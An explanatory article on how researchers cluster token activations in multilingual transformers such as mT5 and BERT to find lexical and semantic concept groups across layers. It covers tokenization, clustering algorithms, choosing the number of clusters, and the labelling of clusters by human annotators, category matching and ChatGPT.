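# Lexical and Semantic Concept Clusters Across the Layers of Multilingual Encoder-Decoder Transformers

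## What are mT5, its layers and concept clusters?

mT5 is a multilingual language model that Google researchers released in 2020. It represents each word of a text as a list of numbers, a vector, and revises that vector step by step as the text passes through its layers. Researchers who want to know what a layer holds can collect the vectors of many thousands of words at that layer and have a clustering algorithm sort them into groups of close neighbours. Mousi, Durrani and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Alignment in Shared Cross-lingual Spaces*, did this with mT5. In a lower layer they found a group of English words that end in "-ly". At layer 12 they found a group of English colour words.

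The same contrast appeared in German, with a lower-layer group of words ending in "-lich" and a layer-12 group of colour words. The two colour groups are almost word-for-word translations of each other, but the two suffix groups need not be. For example, the German for "quickly" is "schnell", which doesn't end in "-lich".

Mousi and colleagues claim, based on examples like these and counts of matching groups, that the lower layers of multilingual models mostly group words by form, which differs from language to language, and the deeper layers group more of them by meaning, which languages share. They write that lower layers are "predominantly engaged in learning word morphology", which leaves room for some groups based on meaning in the lower layers and some based on spelling near the top.

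### From text to activations

mT5 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer does not take in words as such. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into subword tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have a token of their own. Rarer ones come apart, so that a tokenizer might cut "hesitantly" into "hesit", "ant" and "ly". The cuts follow the statistics of a large body of text and only sometimes coincide with grammar. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, contrast the string "ome", which means nothing by itself, with "ful", which turns a noun into an adjective.

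The embedding layer, counted as layer 0, comes next. It is a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary, and it replaces each token of the text with the matching row, a vector of 768 numbers in the base version of mT5. The vector that a model computes for a token at a given layer is called the token's activation, or hidden state.

Activations at layer 0 don't depend on context, so the token "bank" gets the same row in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. In mT5 they don't depend on position either. The model copies its design from T5, an English model that Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues built in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), and T5 brings in word order only later, during attention. Any groups among single tokens at layer 0 therefore depend only on the vocabulary entries.

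Above the embedding layer stands a stack of blocks, each with the same parts but its own learned weights. The first part is self-attention, which lets a token take in information from other tokens. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, define it as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each token, the block computes three vectors from the current activation: a query, a key and a value. The matrices Q, K and V hold these vectors for the whole sequence, and d is the length of a key. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key scores how much the first should draw on the second. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to one. Each token then receives a weighted average of the values, so "bank" can have a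 different vector next to "river". A block runs several of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel.

The second part of the block is a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately and moves no information between tokens.

Neither part overwrites its input. Each adds its output to what was there before. If h is the activation that enters a block, the block computes

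a = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h′ = a + FeedForward(Norm(a))

where Norm rescales the vector and h′ is the activation that leaves. (This is T5's arrangement; the original transformer applied the rescaling after the addition.) Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After 12 such blocks, a token's activation is its layer-0 embedding plus 24 additions, two from each block. All layers thus produce vectors of the same length, and the same clustering method works on any of them. The sum also gives the original embedding a direct path to the top of the stack. For words to regroup by meaning in a later layer, the additions have to outweigh or cancel some of the differences that were there at the start.

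### Encoder, decoder and cross-attention

Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer for translation, with an encoder stack that reads the input and a decoder stack that writes the output. When the model translates "That is good." into "Das ist gut.", the encoder computes an activation for every English token at every layer, and each token can attend to all the others, before and after it. The decoder then produces the German one token at a time. A mask on its self-attention lets each German token attend only to itself and earlier German tokens.

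Decoder blocks have a third part, cross-attention, between self-attention and the feed-forward network. Its queries come from the decoder, and its keys and values come from the output of the encoder's last layer. Every German position can therefore attend to every English one, and information from the English sentence reaches the decoder only through cross-attention. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows T5's attention patterns as a grid of which positions can attend to which: a full square for the encoder, a full rectangle for cross-attention, and a triangle for the decoder's self-attention, which covers only the current and earlier positions.

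The two stacks therefore hold different kinds of activation. An encoder activation for "good" describes a word in a complete sentence, while a decoder activation at "ist" is used to choose the next word, "gut". BERT, the English model used in much of the earlier clustering work, has only an encoder, as do its multilingual relatives mBERT and XLM-R. In those models "layer 12" refers to a single layer, but in mT5 it could be the top of either stack. Mousi and colleagues' caption for their colour clusters does not specify which.

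### How mT5 was built

Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) designed mT5 as a multilingual model that would depart as little as possible from T5. They collected text from 71 monthly scrapes of the public web and kept every language with at least 10,000 pages. Their language detector distinguished 107 "languages", but six of these were languages already counted, written in a second script, such as Russian in Latin letters. That leaves 101 languages.

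The amount of web text varies greatly across languages, so mT5 was trained on a more even sample. The probability of drawing text from a language with |L| examples was proportional to |L| raised to the power 0.3, so a language with a thousand times as many examples as another appeared about eight times as often. In tests on a larger version of the model, raising the exponent to 0.7 improved performance in Russian but reduced it in Swahili.

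mT5's vocabulary has 250,000 entries, up from T5's 32,000. In the base version, the embedding table accounts for 192 million of the 580 million parameters, about a third. Languages share this vocabulary, as *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (Dang, Raviv and Galke, 2024) notes in comparing mT5 with a model that works on single bytes. When a German word and an English word contain the same token, that token has the same vector at layer 0 in both, whether or not the words are related in meaning.

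mT5 learned by filling in gaps, a task that goes by the name of span corruption. Raffel and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." The procedure removes "for inviting" and "last" and puts a distinct marker in each gap. The encoder receives the damaged sentence, and the decoder has to produce the missing words, each stretch preceded by its marker. For mT5 the procedure hid 15% of the tokens, in stretches of three on average, over roughly a trillion tokens of text.

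This training included no translation pairs, such as an English sentence with its German equivalent, and the task never required the model to move from one language to another. *MT6* (2021) describes a later variant that adds translation pairs, so matching groups of English and German colours would be less surprising in that model. In mT5, the match needs an explanation other than training on translations.

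mT5's behaviour also provides evidence that it links words across languages. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 (trained it further on a specific task) on English question answering only, then tested it on passages in other languages, where it was supposed to copy the answer out of the passage. Sometimes it translated instead. "Seis años" came out as "six years", and one answer began the Russian word for chloroplast in English and finished it in Cyrillic. They called this accidental translation and found it most often in the two smallest versions of mT5. It shows that the fine-tuned model can get from a Spanish phrase to an English one, but not which layers make the connection. Clustering might help locate them.

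mT5 comes in five sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, and Mousi and colleagues studied the base version. They describe it as having 13 layers, including the embedding layer, and 768 dimensions. The configuration file for a model built on mT5-base, hosted on the website Hugging Face, also lists 12 encoder blocks, 12 decoder blocks and vectors of 768 numbers. Mousi and colleagues sampled layers 0, 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12.

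### Concept clusters, and what "lexical" means

A concept cluster is a group of word occurrences whose activation vectors at one layer lie close together. The clustering algorithm receives only these vectors and the number of groups to form. A person or another language model then tries to name what the words in each group have in common, and a group with a plausible name counts as a concept.

A cluster's members are individual occurrences of words, so the same word can fall into different clusters in different sentences. Dalvi and colleagues found two clusters of decimal numbers in BERT that looked nearly identical as lists and differed only in context. One held numbers from percentages, as in "9.6%", and the other held numbers from sums of money, as in "9.6 billion Euros".

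Words can have several kinds of property in common. The examples in the table come from the same paper.

| Type of cluster | What the members share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Word form: a prefix, a suffix, some other string of letters, capitals | Words that begin with "anti" |
| Morphological | A grammatical form that the build of the word expresses | Verbs in the first person singular |
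| Syntactic | A place or role in the sentence | Words that occur at a certain position in a sentence |
| Semantic | Meaning or topic | Names of ice-hockey teams |

The types overlap, most of all the first two. As Dang and colleagues use the term, morphology concerns how meaningful units of words combine to express grammatical information, and many of those units are also fixed strings of letters. Annotators labelled one BERT cluster of words ending in "-est" both lexical, because the words shared a suffix, and morphological, because they were superlatives. The "-ly" cluster in mT5 is hard to classify for the same reason. Mousi and colleagues call such suffix groups "lexical concepts" and, a few lines later, "derivational morphology", the making of new words from old ones, as "quickly" comes from "quick". The words in a group can sometimes show which label fits. If "family" and "July" appear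 with "quickly", spelling is the only obvious thing the words share, whereas grammar would explain a group of only adverbs equally well.

The word "lexical" can also mislead linguists. Lexical semantics is the study of what single words mean, so a linguist could reasonably expect a lexical cluster to be a set of synonyms. In work on concept clusters, the term refers to form, though not consistently. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) classify letter strings, affixes and capitalisation as lexical concepts, but they also call WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, a "lexical ontology". A group of colour words is semantic in the sense that matters for mT5, even though each member is a single word.

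### The line of work

Before the mT5 study, Dalvi and colleagues clustered BERT's activations, labelled a sample of the final layer's clusters by hand, and reported that shallow lexical concepts dominate the lower layers while higher layers learn semantic relations. Sajjad and colleagues replaced the hand labelling with automatic matching against existing linguistic categories, which let them compare seven models, two of them multilingual and none an encoder-decoder. In 2024, Mousi and colleagues applied the method to mT5, mBERT and XLM-R, and added measures of how well clusters match across languages.

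Later research has studied where such matches come from, mostly with methods other than clustering. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) examines checkpoints from the training of EuroLLM, a newer multilingual model, and finds that concept spaces shared between languages arise early. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) uses models that were each trained on a single language and recovers the hidden states of one from those of another by a rotation. So part of the agreement between languages may come from the structure of language and of the world it describes, which would help explain how mT5 could group German and English colours alike without training on translation pairs.

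## How are token activations grouped into clusters?

The colour and suffix groups in mT5 come from a procedure that Dalvi and colleagues developed for BERT. Researchers choose a set of sentences, limit how often each word may occur, run the model, combine subword vectors into one vector per word, and cluster each layer's vectors separately. Mousi and colleagues followed the same steps for mT5 but replaced Ward's agglomerative clustering with k-means, which needs far less memory.

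### From sentences to word vectors

Dalvi and colleagues randomly sampled 250,000 sentences, about 5 million tokens, from a collection of 2018 news articles. That was more than they could cluster, so they discarded words that occurred only once, words that occurred more than ten times, and closed-class words, which belong to small fixed sets, such as "the", "of" and "she". About 210,000 tokens remained.

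Sajjad and colleagues drew a sample of the same size but selected words differently. They dropped every word with fewer than ten occurrences and kept ten occurrences of each remaining word, which left 25,000 distinct words. This rule favours common words, while the other sample's rule favours rare ones. Neither sample matches the word frequencies of running text, where a few words make up much of every page. When Sajjad and colleagues repeated their analysis with words that occurred two to ten times, the overall layer patterns stayed similar. The results for two word lists based on meaning and psychology changed slightly, which they attributed to the many proper nouns in the new sample.

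For mT5, Mousi and colleagues used transcripts of TED talks and their translations, so that each language contributed the same content. They write that they "filter out representations that appear at least 10 times". This could mean they removed the frequent words or kept only those, so it is unclear which part of the vocabulary their clusters cover.

The model then processes each sentence in full, and the researchers save the activations at every layer they want to study. When the tokenizer splits a word into several subword tokens, the word has several vectors, which Dalvi and colleagues averaged. Mousi and colleagues do not specify how they combined subword vectors.

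Averaging matters most at layer 0. Suppose the tokenizer splits "quickly" into "quick" and "ly", and "warmly" into "warm" and "ly". If q, w and s are the layer-0 vectors of "quick", "warm" and "ly", the averaged vectors are (q + s)/2 and (w + s)/2. Their difference is (q − w)/2, because s cancels. Two words with different endings would usually lie further apart. Some grouping by spelling at layer 0 therefore comes from how the tokenizer splits words and how the researchers average the vectors, before any transformer block has run.

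Clustering each layer separately means that the groups at layer 3 have no built-in connection to the groups at layer 12. Researchers can compare the two layers only by what the groups contain.

### Ward's method and k-means

Both algorithms try to form compact groups. They measure compactness by the within-cluster sum of squares:

W = Σₖ Σ ‖x − μₖ‖²

Here μₖ is the centroid of cluster k, the average of its vectors. The inner sum runs over the vectors x in that cluster, and the outer sum runs over all K clusters. W is zero if every vector equals its centroid, and it grows as clusters spread out.

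Agglomerative clustering builds groups from the bottom up. At the start, every vector is a cluster of its own. The algorithm merges two clusters, then another two, until only K remain. Under Ward's rule, it always chooses the pair whose merger raises W the least. For clusters A and B with |A| and |B| members, the increase is

ΔW = (|A| · |B| / (|A| + |B|)) · ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

The algorithm merges clusters with nearby centroids early, and it merges two small clusters before two large ones whose centroids are the same distance apart. It never undoes a merge, so an early choice can rule out a better grouping later.

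The record of mergers forms a tree, which shows how small groups combine into larger ones. Dalvi and colleagues showed annotators pairs of sibling clusters, which the algorithm would have merged next, and asked if the combined group still had a meaning. The annotators said yes for 142 of 187 clusters. For example, a cluster of American rock bands and a cluster of British rock bands combine into a cluster of rock bands.

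K-means, which produces no tree, starts with K centroids and repeats two steps. It assigns every vector to the nearest centroid, then moves each centroid to the average of the vectors assigned to it. Neither step can raise W, so the process converges. It may converge on a poor grouping, so researchers usually run it several times from different starting points and keep the result with the lowest W.

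### An example with four words

Imagine a layer with two dimensions instead of 768, and four words at these points:

- "quickly" at (4, 1)
- "warmly" at (4, 0)
- "quick" at (0, 1)
- "warm" at (0, 0)

The first axis represents the suffix, and the second represents the meaning. An algorithm has to form two clusters.

Grouping by suffix puts "quickly" with "warmly" around the centroid (4, 0.5), and "quick" with "warm" around (0, 0.5). Each word lies 0.5 from its centroid, so W, the sum of the squared distances, is 4 × 0.25 = 1. Grouping by meaning puts "quickly" with "quick" around (2, 1), and "warmly" with "warm" around (2, 0). Each word lies 2 from its centroid, so W is 4 × 4 = 16. The suffix grouping is therefore much better by this measure, since a lower W means tighter clusters.

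If the axes swap scales, the suffix makes a difference of 1 and the meaning a difference of 4. "Quickly" then moves to (1, 4), "warmly" to (1, 0) and "quick" to (0, 4).

| Grouping | W with the original scales | W with the scales swapped |
|---|---|---|
| By suffix: quickly + warmly, quick + warm | 1 | 16 |
| By meaning: quickly + quick, warmly + warm | 16 | 1 |
| By neither: quickly + warm, warmly + quick | 17 | 17 |

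The best clustering has flipped, although both layouts contain the same information. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a given property off a model's activations, could recover the suffix and the meaning perfectly from either layout. Clusters show only which property dominates the distances between vectors, so they can miss other properties that are present.

The change in mT5 from suffix groups in a lower layer to colour groups at layer 12 could therefore have happened because differences in meaning grew, differences in form shrank, or both. The lower layer may already have encoded meaning, and layer 12 may still encode spelling. Scaling up all of a layer's vectors by the same factor would not change which grouping is best, because every W would rise by the same proportion.

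The example also shows why k-means needs several starts. If the starting centroids in the original layout are "quickly" and "warmly", "quick" is nearer to "quickly" and "warm" to "warmly", so the algorithm forms the meaning groups and stops at a W of 16. Of the six possible pairs of starting words, two lead to this result and four lead to the suffix groups. Ward's method reaches the suffix groups directly, with two mergers that each add 0.5 to W.

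### Why memory forced a change of algorithm

Ward's method needs the distance between every pair of vectors. For 200,000 vectors, a full distance table has 40 billion entries and takes up 320 GB at eight bytes per entry. The vectors need only about 0.6 GB at four bytes per number. Dalvi and colleagues put the total memory at about 400 GB, and doubling the number of vectors would roughly quadruple it.

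They considered other rules for merging clusters, but each makes its own assumptions about the structure of the space and the noise in the data. Both groups reduced the sample size instead of compressing the vectors first. Sajjad and colleagues decided against compression because it might lose information.

K-means compares vectors only with centroids, so its memory grows as N(D + K) for N vectors of D numbers each and K clusters. Memory for agglomerative clustering grows as N². At N = 200,000, D = 768 and K = 600, K-means stores about 274 million numbers, while agglomerative clustering stores 40 billion.

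*Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2023) compared the two algorithms to find out whether the less computationally demanding one gives worse clusters. The comparison also included the Leaders algorithm, which first replaces each group of nearby vectors with their average and then applies agglomerative clustering to the averages.

Nobody knows the true clusters in a model's activations, so the researchers used parts of speech as a substitute. They fine-tuned BERT to label English words with their parts of speech, which pulls the activations in the higher layers towards those categories. They then clustered the activations with K set to 600 and calculated alignment and coverage. Alignment is the percentage of clusters in which at least 95% of the words belong to one part of speech. Coverage is the percentage of parts of speech that have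 at least one such cluster.

| Algorithm | Word vectors | Alignment, layer 12 | Coverage, layer 12 | Processor time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 13.8 hours | 450 GB |
| K-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Leaders | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% | 14.2 hours | 421 GB |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% | 9.0 hours | 14 GB |

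(Time and memory are averages over layers 10 to 12.)

On the same 245,000 vectors, k-means had higher alignment and equal coverage. It could also process the full dataset, which raised both figures further. K-means did not outperform Leaders in every model. In XLM-R, the only multilingual model in the comparison, the two methods were nearly tied, with alignment of about 56% and coverage of 64.4%. Both scored higher than agglomerative clustering on the smaller sample.

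More data also helped in another test. Hawasly and colleagues clustered activations from Llama-2, a much larger English-centred model, with and without a frequency filter. The filter removed about half of the data by excluding words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times. With the filter, coverage fell from 55.6% to 28.9%, and alignment from 27.5% to 22.2%. The BERT studies may therefore have missed some groups because of their strict word limits.

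These results support k-means as a practical replacement, but the comparison covers only the top layers of fine-tuned models and categories defined for English. It does not show that both algorithms would find the same suffix groups in a lower layer of the base mT5, which has not been fine-tuned to match a set of labels.

Cluster sizes also differ between the algorithms. On the same data, the median k-means cluster had 319 words and the median agglomerative cluster had 275. Agglomerative clustering also produced more small clusters and a longer tail of large ones. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024), a study of how to group word uses by meaning, describes k-means as assuming that clusters are nearly round and similar in size, and agglomerative clustering as making no assumption about shape. That contrast is weaker for Ward's version of agglomerative clustering, which, like k-means, minimises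 the sum of squares and so tends to produce compact groups.

A preference for equal-sized clusters can be a problem with language, where some categories are much larger than others. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) examines how to find repeated words in unlabelled speech. Real word frequencies are very uneven, and k-means fitted them poorly. Agglomerative clustering recovered the distinct words better in all three languages tested. In mT5, the same preference could split a large category over several clusters or add unrelated words to the cluster for a small one, such as colours. Capping the occurrences of each word would reduce the unevenness but not remove it, because some categories contain more words than others.

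For mT5, each k-means run took 30 GB of memory. Extracting the activations now took the most, at 500 GB.

### How many clusters?

Neither algorithm determines K, so the researchers have to set it. Two standard methods exist for this, and both failed on BERT-type models.

The elbow method involves plotting W against K and looking for a bend, after which extra clusters reduce W only slightly. In the four-word example, the lowest possible W is 17 with one cluster, 1 with two, 0.5 with three and 0 with four, so the bend is clearly at two. Sajjad and colleagues found no bend in real activations. W kept falling as K rose, and choosing K to lower W produced many clusters with fewer than five words.

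Such tiny clusters can make the results look better than they are. Sajjad and colleagues give the example of a cluster that contains only "good" and "great". It counts as a perfect match for the category "adjective", but two words are too few to show much about how the model organises adjectives. Many such clusters would raise the score for almost any category.

The silhouette method compares how close a vector is to its own cluster and to the nearest other cluster. If a is the average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, the vector's score is

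(b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the vector fits its cluster well, and a negative score means it is closer to another cluster. In the four-word example, every word scores about 0.75 in the suffix grouping and about −0.36 in the meaning grouping. On the real activations, the average score was highest at K = 10, but ten clusters for 25,000 distinct words are too few to separate colours from occupations.

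The researchers chose the number of clusters, K, by looking at the resulting clusters. Sajjad and colleagues tried values from 200 to 1,600 in steps of 200 and settled on 1,000, though they acknowledge that this may not be the best value. Dalvi and colleagues had also used 1,000 for BERT, to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five distinct words. Hawasly and colleagues used 600. Mousi and colleagues also used 600 for mT5 and report consistent patterns for values between 600 and 1,400.

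K, the number of clusters, determines how finely the activations are grouped. Two clusters separate the four words only by suffix, while four clusters put each word on its own and so also separate them by meaning. A group labelled "words ending in -ly" at K = 600 might split into adverbs of speed and adverbs of emotion at a higher K, without any change in the model. Researchers can see this with Ward's method by cutting the same tree at different heights, but with k-means they have to run the algorithm again.

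### Codebooks and sparse autoencoders

Newer methods learn the groups by training a small neural network on the activations. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, use a codebook, a list of 400 learned vectors that each stand for one concept. Their network has an encoder and a decoder of its own, which are unrelated to the two stacks of mT5. The encoder turns an activation h into a vector z. The method replaces z with the nearest codebook vector e, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original activation from e alone. If ĥ is the rebuilt activation, training minimises

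‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25 · ‖z − e‖²

The first term rewards codes that preserve information about the activation. The second keeps the encoder's output close to its assigned code. After each batch, every codebook vector moves a little towards the average of the vectors assigned to it, as a centroid does in k-means. If a code goes unused for 100 training steps, the method can move it to a vector that the existing codes represent badly.

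Because the network processes the data in small batches, its memory use hardly depends on the size of the dataset. In a test with activations from Qwen, a family of decoder-only models, it used 1.9 GB for 10,000 tokens and 2.5 GB for 500,000. K-means used 1.8 GB and 17.5 GB for the same samples. Agglomerative clustering needed 229 GB for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger samples. The codebook took about nine minutes for 500,000 tokens, and k-means took about seven.

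The comparison between methods depends on the measure. Yu and colleagues tested four models on three text-classification tasks, for twelve combinations. They had three language models rank how well each method's concepts explained the classifier's answers. The codebook ranked best in eight combinations, agglomerative clustering in three and k-means in one. They also removed each concept's direction from the activation and measured the change in the classifier's confidence. The codebook had the largest effect in seven combinations and k-means in the other five, often by small margins. Agglomerative clustering had a larger effect than k-means in six combinations and a smaller one in five, with one tie, while the rankings favoured it more clearly. The advantage that Hawasly and colleagues found for k-means therefore did not appear in these tests. None of the four models is an encoder-decoder.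 *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) applies a related codebook method across layers instead of within one.

The four-word example also applies to a codebook, because each activation still receives exactly one code and the best reconstruction for a code is the average of the activations that share it. With two codes, the reconstruction error would again be 1 for the suffix grouping and 16 for the meaning grouping.

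Sparse autoencoders lift the restriction to one concept. They also rebuild activations, but from a weighted sum:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The d's are learned directions called features, b is a constant vector, and the f's are weights that differ from token to token. Training keeps most of the weights at zero, so each token uses only a few features. In the four-word example, one feature could represent the suffix and another the meaning of "quick". "Quickly" would use both, with weights of 4 and 1, and "quick" would use only the second. The representation could therefore capture both form and meaning. Strong differences still have an advantage, because if there are too few features to represent every difference, dropping a feature with small weights increases the reconstruction error less.

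Sparse autoencoder features are harder to compare with clusters. Yu and colleagues converted the features of existing sparse autoencoders for Qwen and Gemma into groups of tokens. When they assigned each Qwen token from a set of news articles to only its strongest feature, they got 1,834 groups, compared with 399 from the codebook. This loses the main advantage of sparse autoencoders, because each token again belongs to only one group. When they grouped tokens by their five strongest features, they got 176,251 groups. Most of these are too specific to serve as categories, so researchers who want to count lexical and semantic concepts at each layer would have to label the features instead.

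## How is a cluster judged lexical or semantic, and what did BERT-type models show?

Clustering groups words but doesn't label the groups, so whether a group counts as lexical or semantic depends on who or what labels it and which labels are available. Researchers have assigned labels using human annotators, automatic matching with existing word categories, and language models. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes predefined categories and human labels as common sources of ground truth for concepts.

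The three methods give very different shares of semantic clusters for BERT's final layer. Automatic matching also gives conflicting trends across layers, because some categories of meaning match more clusters in the higher layers and others match fewer.

### Labels from human annotators

Annotation is expensive, so Dalvi and colleagues had people label clusters from BERT's final layer only, choosing 279 of the 1,000 at random. Three annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, with frequent words in larger type, along with sentences containing the words. They first decided whether the cluster was meaningful. If it was, they gave it a new name or one from the list built up in earlier rounds. A final step settled disagreements.

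The annotators found 243 clusters (87.1%) meaningful and 36 not. To measure how reliable these judgements were, Dalvi and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed rate of agreement, and Pₑ is the rate expected if people gave the same mix of answers at random. P was 0.917 on average, and κ was 0.61. κ is much lower because most answers were "yes". Two people who each said "yes" to a random 87% of clusters would agree about 78% of the time.

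On a widely used scale, 0.61 counts as "substantial" agreement. But the figure measures each annotator's agreement with the consolidated answer, which that annotator had helped to shape, so agreement between independent annotators was probably lower. It also covers only the yes-or-no question, so it doesn't show how often two people would choose the same name.

The clusters were given 174 different labels: 152 semantic, 11 lexical, 10 morphological and one syntactic. These counts are a poor guide to how many clusters were semantic, because ice hockey, cricket and rugby each have their own label, while the single lexical label "title case" covers many clusters of names. *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?* (Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi, 2023), published a year before the work on mT5, reports that 68.4% of the clusters were semantic, 16.7% lexical, 3.0% morphological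 and 2.2% syntactic, and that 9.7% had no interpretation.

The instructions probably raised the share of clusters labeled semantic, because annotators had to look for shared meaning first, then syntax, then anything else. This order matters because many clusters, like the "-est" superlatives, fit several labels. A cluster of words ending in "-year-old" got four labels: two lexical ones for the hyphens and the suffix, one for being adjectives, and a semantic one for age. An annotator limited to one type could justify any of these three types for that cluster.

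### Matching clusters to known categories

Human labels for one layer can't show how clusters change with depth, so Dalvi and colleagues used existing word categories instead, and Sajjad and colleagues extended the approach to seven models. A program first labels the words in the sample using several sets of categories.

| Inventory | What it sorts words by | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, suffixes, casing | Spelling | The word's own letters |
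| Part-of-speech tags | Grammatical class, such as plural noun | A classifier that reads the sentence |
| Semantic tags | Kinds of meaning, such as colour, role or past event | A classifier that reads the sentence |
| Chunking and CCG tags | Place in the structure of a phrase or sentence | A classifier that reads the sentence |
| WordNet | Broad areas of meaning, such as food or cognition | A dictionary |
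| LIWC | Themes that psychologists study, such as emotion or work | A word list |

The classifiers were between 94.9% and 96.9% accurate on test data. All were built on BERT, which might slightly favour clusters from BERT and similar models.

The next step is to decide if a cluster matches a category. Sajjad and colleagues define the match between a human category z and a cluster c as

Λ(z, c) = 1 if (Σ_w′ Σ_w δ(w, w′)) / J ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

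Here w′ runs over the distinct words in the category and w over the distinct words in the cluster. The function δ equals 1 when the two words are the same and 0 otherwise, so the double sum counts the words that the cluster and the category share. J is the number of words in the category, and the threshold θ is 0.9.

The printed formula thus requires a cluster to contain at least 90% of a category. Suppose a cluster consists of 25 adverbs, and the sample has 1,000 adverbs in all. The formula gives 25/1,000, or 2.5%, so the cluster fails to match "adverb" even though it contains only adverbs. Dividing by the size of the cluster instead gives 25/25, or 100%, and the cluster matches.

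The denominator is almost certainly a slip. Sajjad and colleagues count their cluster of "good" and "great" as a match for "adjective" because over 90% of its words are adjectives. Dalvi and colleagues likewise require 90% of the cluster's tokens to have the label. The results also fit only this reading. In mBERT, an average of 26% of clusters matched a part-of-speech tag, which is about 260 clusters per layer, and the inventory has only 48 tags. Under the printed formula, each of those clusters would need to contain nearly every word with its tag. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, apply the method to models of computer code and divide by the size of the cluster. The intended rule is therefore

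|c ∩ z| / |c| ≥ 0.9

where |c ∩ z| is the number of words they share and |c| is the number of words in the cluster.

This rule favours some inventories over others. A broad category such as "singular noun" can match many clusters, because a cluster needs to contain only a small part of it. The rule also favours letter strings, because any string of two or more letters can serve as a category, and Dalvi and colleagues chose whichever string fitted the most words in the cluster.

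Clusters that mix categories can go unmatched. One cluster contained past, present and "-ing" forms of verbs with similar meanings. A person could easily name it, but it matched no single part-of-speech tag. When Sajjad and colleagues merged the tags into broader classes, such as all verbs, the share of matching clusters rose from 13% to 42% in the cased version of BERT, which distinguishes capital letters. With the original categories, the share of clusters that matched no category in any inventory ranged from 27.6% in XLM-R to 56.4% in XLNet. Most of these clusters fit a combination of two or three categories, such as place names plus the adjectives derived from them.

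Automatic and human labels can also be combined. *ConceptX* (2022) describes an annotation platform that first labels clusters by matching, so people don't have to label the categories a program can recognise.

### Labels from a language model

A language model can label far more clusters than people can and doesn't need a fixed list of categories. In the 2023 study, Mousi and colleagues gave ChatGPT the words in each cluster and asked for "a short and concise label". They eventually labelled 39,000 clusters from several models this way. To test the labels, they had three people judge ChatGPT's labels for BERT clusters that already had human ones.

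The judges found 244 of 269 labels (90.7%) acceptable, with a kappa of 0.71. A majority rated 181 of the acceptable labels (about two thirds of all 269) as accurate and 60 as imprecise. The judges agreed much less on this question, with a kappa of 0.34 in the results table and 0.31 in the text. ChatGPT's labels were as good as or better than the human labels in 75.5% of cases and worse in 21.6%.

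These scores don't show ChatGPT's bias toward semantic labels. It gave semantic labels to 85.5% of the clusters and lexical labels to 1.1%, while people had called 16.7% lexical. The prompt tended to produce names for shared meaning even when there was none. For example, ChatGPT labelled a cluster of verbs in the third person singular "Actions/Events in News Articles". The same prompt could make a lower layer full of suffix groups look semantic, which would distort comparisons between layers.

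When Mousi and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the letter string that the words in a cluster shared, it corrected all the labels it had got wrong for clusters based on form. But this approach requires researchers to choose whether to ask about shared letters or shared meaning, and a cluster such as "-year-old" has a good answer to both questions. Asking both about every cluster at every layer would avoid letting the choice of prompt decide whether a cluster is labeled lexical or semantic.

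Context helped in other cases. Given only a list of words, ChatGPT labelled a cluster of cricket scores "Numerical Data". With ten example sentences, it identified the topic as cricket. Adding sentences improved 11 of the 40 remaining labels that were worse than the human ones. Sharma and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4o, which labelled "<" an opening bracket until they supplied the surrounding code. After they rewrote the prompt and added examples, a single expert annotator found 95.8% of its labels acceptable.

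ChatGPT also named 21 of 26 clusters that people could not interpret. Mousi and colleagues count this as a success, and it may be, but a language model can probably find a plausible name for almost any list of words. Having ChatGPT label random lists of words would show how often this happens.

The three methods lead to very different descriptions of BERT's final layer.

| Method | Semantic clusters | Lexical clusters |
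|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 68.4% | 16.7% |
| ChatGPT, default prompt | 85.5% | 1.1% |
| Automatic matching | at most 15.0% | at most 24.9% |

The last row is based on Dalvi and colleagues' matches for all 1,000 clusters. The semantic figure is the sum of the matches for semantic tags (96 clusters), WordNet (39) and LIWC (15), and the lexical figure is the sum for casing (229) and letter strings (20). Both are upper limits, because a cluster that matches more than one inventory can be counted more than once. The semantic share is low partly because the inventories divide meaning differently from the way people do. Annotators used labels such as "wine-related", which could cover drinks, places and people, but WordNet puts these in separate categories.

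The percentage of clusters judged semantic is hard to interpret without knowing the labelling method. Comparisons between layers are more reliable when the same method is used for every layer, since its bias may then affect them all similarly.

### How the matches change with depth

Sajjad and colleagues compared the layers of seven 12-layer models: cased and uncased BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, ALBERT, and the multilingual mBERT and XLM-R. They clustered the same 25,000 words, in ten contexts each, at every layer.

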